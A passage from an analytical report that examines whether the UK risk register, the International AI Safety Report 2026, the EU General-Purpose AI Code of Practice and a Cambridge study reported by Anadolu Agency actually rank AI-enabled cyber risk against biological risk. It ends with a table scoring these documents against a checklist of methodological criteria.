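Those new risks include attacks on water and data infrastructure. Because cyber has more entries, comparing a single cyber entry with a single CBRN entry could understate cyber risk. If three independent cyber scenarios each had a 10% chance, for example, the chance of at least one would be 27%. The additional entries don't mean that the government thinks cyber has overtaken biology.

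The register also has no baseline without AI. The guide says AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, but it doesn't show how much of the score is due to AI. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 long-term risks, uses a different method to assess AI itself as a chronic risk.

According to the guide, planners can use the matrix to set priorities, but the matrix doesn't include costs or lead times. The government partly avoids this problem by preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as disrupted essential services. For example, a hospital's backup generator is useful whether a hacker or a storm cuts the power.

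### The International AI Safety Report and the EU code

Some documents that people cite in arguments about priority are closer to lists than rankings. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Prunkl, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) is an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes risk findings in domains such as misuse and says policy recommendations are outside the report's scope. The summary calls AI-enabled crime and fraud "established". That label describes the strength of the evidence and doesn't rank harms by severity, since a well-documented harm can be small.

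Sorting findings by domain doesn't rank cyber risk above or below biological risk. The summary doesn't show whether the full report compares the two, so a claim that "the international scientific report ranks cyber first" needs a supporting passage from the full report.

Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray and Jessica Newman contributed to both this report and the Delphi study, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between wholly independent panels. The overlap is understandable, since the field is small.

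The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CBRN comes first and cyber third, but the code does not give earlier entries more weight.

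The code leaves the estimates to the companies, which must judge the probability and severity of harm from each risk. They can do so in numbers or in words, so one company's "moderate" cyber risk may not be comparable to another's. Companies must also estimate a capability date, meaning when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. If companies published all these estimates in the same form, the estimates would come closer to ranking cyber against CBRN than the code does.

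### The Cambridge report

In June 2026, Anadolu Agency reported on a study of AI misuse from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the agency, the researchers identify cybercrime as "perhaps the most immediate risk posed by advanced AI". This wording is the agency's and should be treated only as a paraphrase.

The claim is narrow. It is about timing, includes "perhaps", and mentions no specific event. The details that follow are about what AI can do, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing convincing phishing emails. On biology, Anadolu Agency reports that current models "remain limited" and that future ones may need stronger oversight. The claim most likely means that AI became useful to criminals earlier in cyber than in biology, which fits the record of first use.

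The article presents cybercrime as an immediate risk, but nothing in it shows that cybercrime is the gravest one, though a hurried reader could infer this from the subheading above the passage, "Cybercrime and misinformation top concerns". It gives no deaths, costs or probabilities for cyber or biological risk, and the one sentence it quotes from the study says only that technology can accelerate both scientific discovery and cybercrime. Its recommendations, which include safety testing and international cooperation, cover AI risks in general and don't put cyber defence ahead of biosecurity.

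"Remain limited" is also hard to interpret without a standard, because a model can give real help with known biological weapons and still be far from being able to design a new pathogen.

### The documents against the checklist

In this table, "not determined" means that the available evidence doesn't settle the point, and "left to companies" means that the EU code leaves the decision to AI developers.

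| | Delphi study | UK register | AI Safety Report | EU code | Cambridge report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels separate | No | Partly: biology is within CBRN | Not determined | Partly: biology is within CBRN | Partly: biology is with chemistry |
| Event defined | Partly: single or cumulative loss is unclear | Yes | Not determined | Partly: no minimum size | Not determined |
| Period stated | Yes, to 2030 | Yes, two years for attacks | Not determined | Not determined | Not determined |
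| Probability and severity separate | Yes, but the order uses an average | Yes | Not determined | Left to companies | Not determined |
| Units comparable | Partly | Partly | Not determined | Left to companies | Not determined |
| Baseline without AI | No | No | Not determined | Not determined | Not determined |
| Uncertainty shown | Yes, except in figures for the mitigated scenario | Partly: broad bands | Not determined | Left to companies | Not determined |
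| Harm separate from action | Yes | Partly | Yes: no policy recommendations | No ranking of either | Not determined |
| Ranks cyber against biology | No | No: only against CBRN, by scenario | Not determined | No | By immediacy only, in Anadolu's paraphrase |
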